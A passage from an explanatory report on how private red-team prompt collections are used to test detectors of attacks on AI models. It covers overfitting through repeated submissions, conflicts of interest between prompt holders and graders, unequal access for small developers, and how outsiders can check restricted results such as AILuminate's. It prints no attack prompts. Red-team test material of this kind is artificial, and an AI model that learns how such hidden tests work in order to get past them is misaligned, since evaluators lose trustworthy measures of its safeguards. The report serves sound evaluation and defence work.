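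Developers can also overfit to a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before publishing the top scorer. Suppose a developer submits 27 versions of a detector, each of which would flag exactly half of the removed prompts. If their errors on the 50 drawn prompts were unrelated, the best-scoring version would flag about 62% of them by chance. Its estimated overall rate would be 84.5% instead of 82%, just short of the 85% requirement. In practice, the gain would usually be smaller because versions of one detector share many mistakes.

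The holder can remove this advantage by testing the chosen version again on a fresh random draw and publishing only that result. Limiting the number of submissions and disclosing how many each developer made would also help. Fresh prompts eventually run out, though, since a collection of 200 provides only four non-overlapping draws of 50. MLCommons deals with this by commissioning reserve prompts, which is harder when only a few experts can write them.

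### Who holds the prompts and who gets access

A developer that holds the removed attacks and also grades its own detector has a conflict of interest. It could choose a convenient threshold, stop testing after a good result, or decide that the prompts its detector missed weren't harmful. Outside companies that run private benchmarks can have a similar conflict. Truong and colleagues warn that a company may shape its benchmark to favour clients who pay it for access or advice.

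It is better for one organisation to supply the prompts and another to grade the results, with the developer doing neither. The AVERI pilot came close to this. MLCommons supplied the prompts, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, although several, including Google DeepMind, give it free use of their models. The separation wasn't complete, since half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that companies could in future pay for audits without being allowed to choose the auditor.

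Vetting may also favour large developers. A big company has lawyers and a security team to satisfy the holder's conditions, and its staff may already know the people who decide who gets access. Small companies and university groups often have neither. Access to models is uneven in a similar way. Trask and colleagues note that only evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as its own employees, tend to get copies of its most valuable models.

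This objection is serious for approved downloads but weaker for testing by the holder. If the developer never sees the prompts, the holder has little reason to investigate the developer and mainly needs to check that the submitted software is safe to run. A small team could then get its detector tested on the same terms as Google. The holder would still have to pay for staff and computing, and fees to cover those costs could exclude small companies even if a large one would hardly notice them.

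### Results that outsiders can't check

Readers have to trust whoever holds a restricted test. Nobody outside MLCommons can rerun AILuminate's official test. MLCommons also keeps secret which models judge the answers and how it combines their verdicts, so that developers can't use the same judges as a filter. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the judges mark many safe answers as harmful, but outsiders can't measure that error on the official prompts or correct for it.

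Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private but making its design public. The organisation behind the SAT, a US university admissions test, does this by keeping active questions secret while publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Without revealing any dangerous prompts, the holder of a red-team dataset could publish the labelling rules, the sampling procedure and the number of prompts drawn and flagged in each group.

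A second evaluator could repeat the test on a separate random draw. In the running example, two independent draws of 50 should give overall estimates within about 3.4 points of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that one evaluator had made a mistake or hadn't drawn the prompts at random, but this check is too weak to reveal small errors.

The holder can also mix released prompts into the secure test. Anyone can run the same detector on those prompts and compare their results with the holder's. A mismatch could mean the holder used a different version or threshold. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether the hidden prompts had the right labels, so the holder would need to let an independent expert read a random sample of them.
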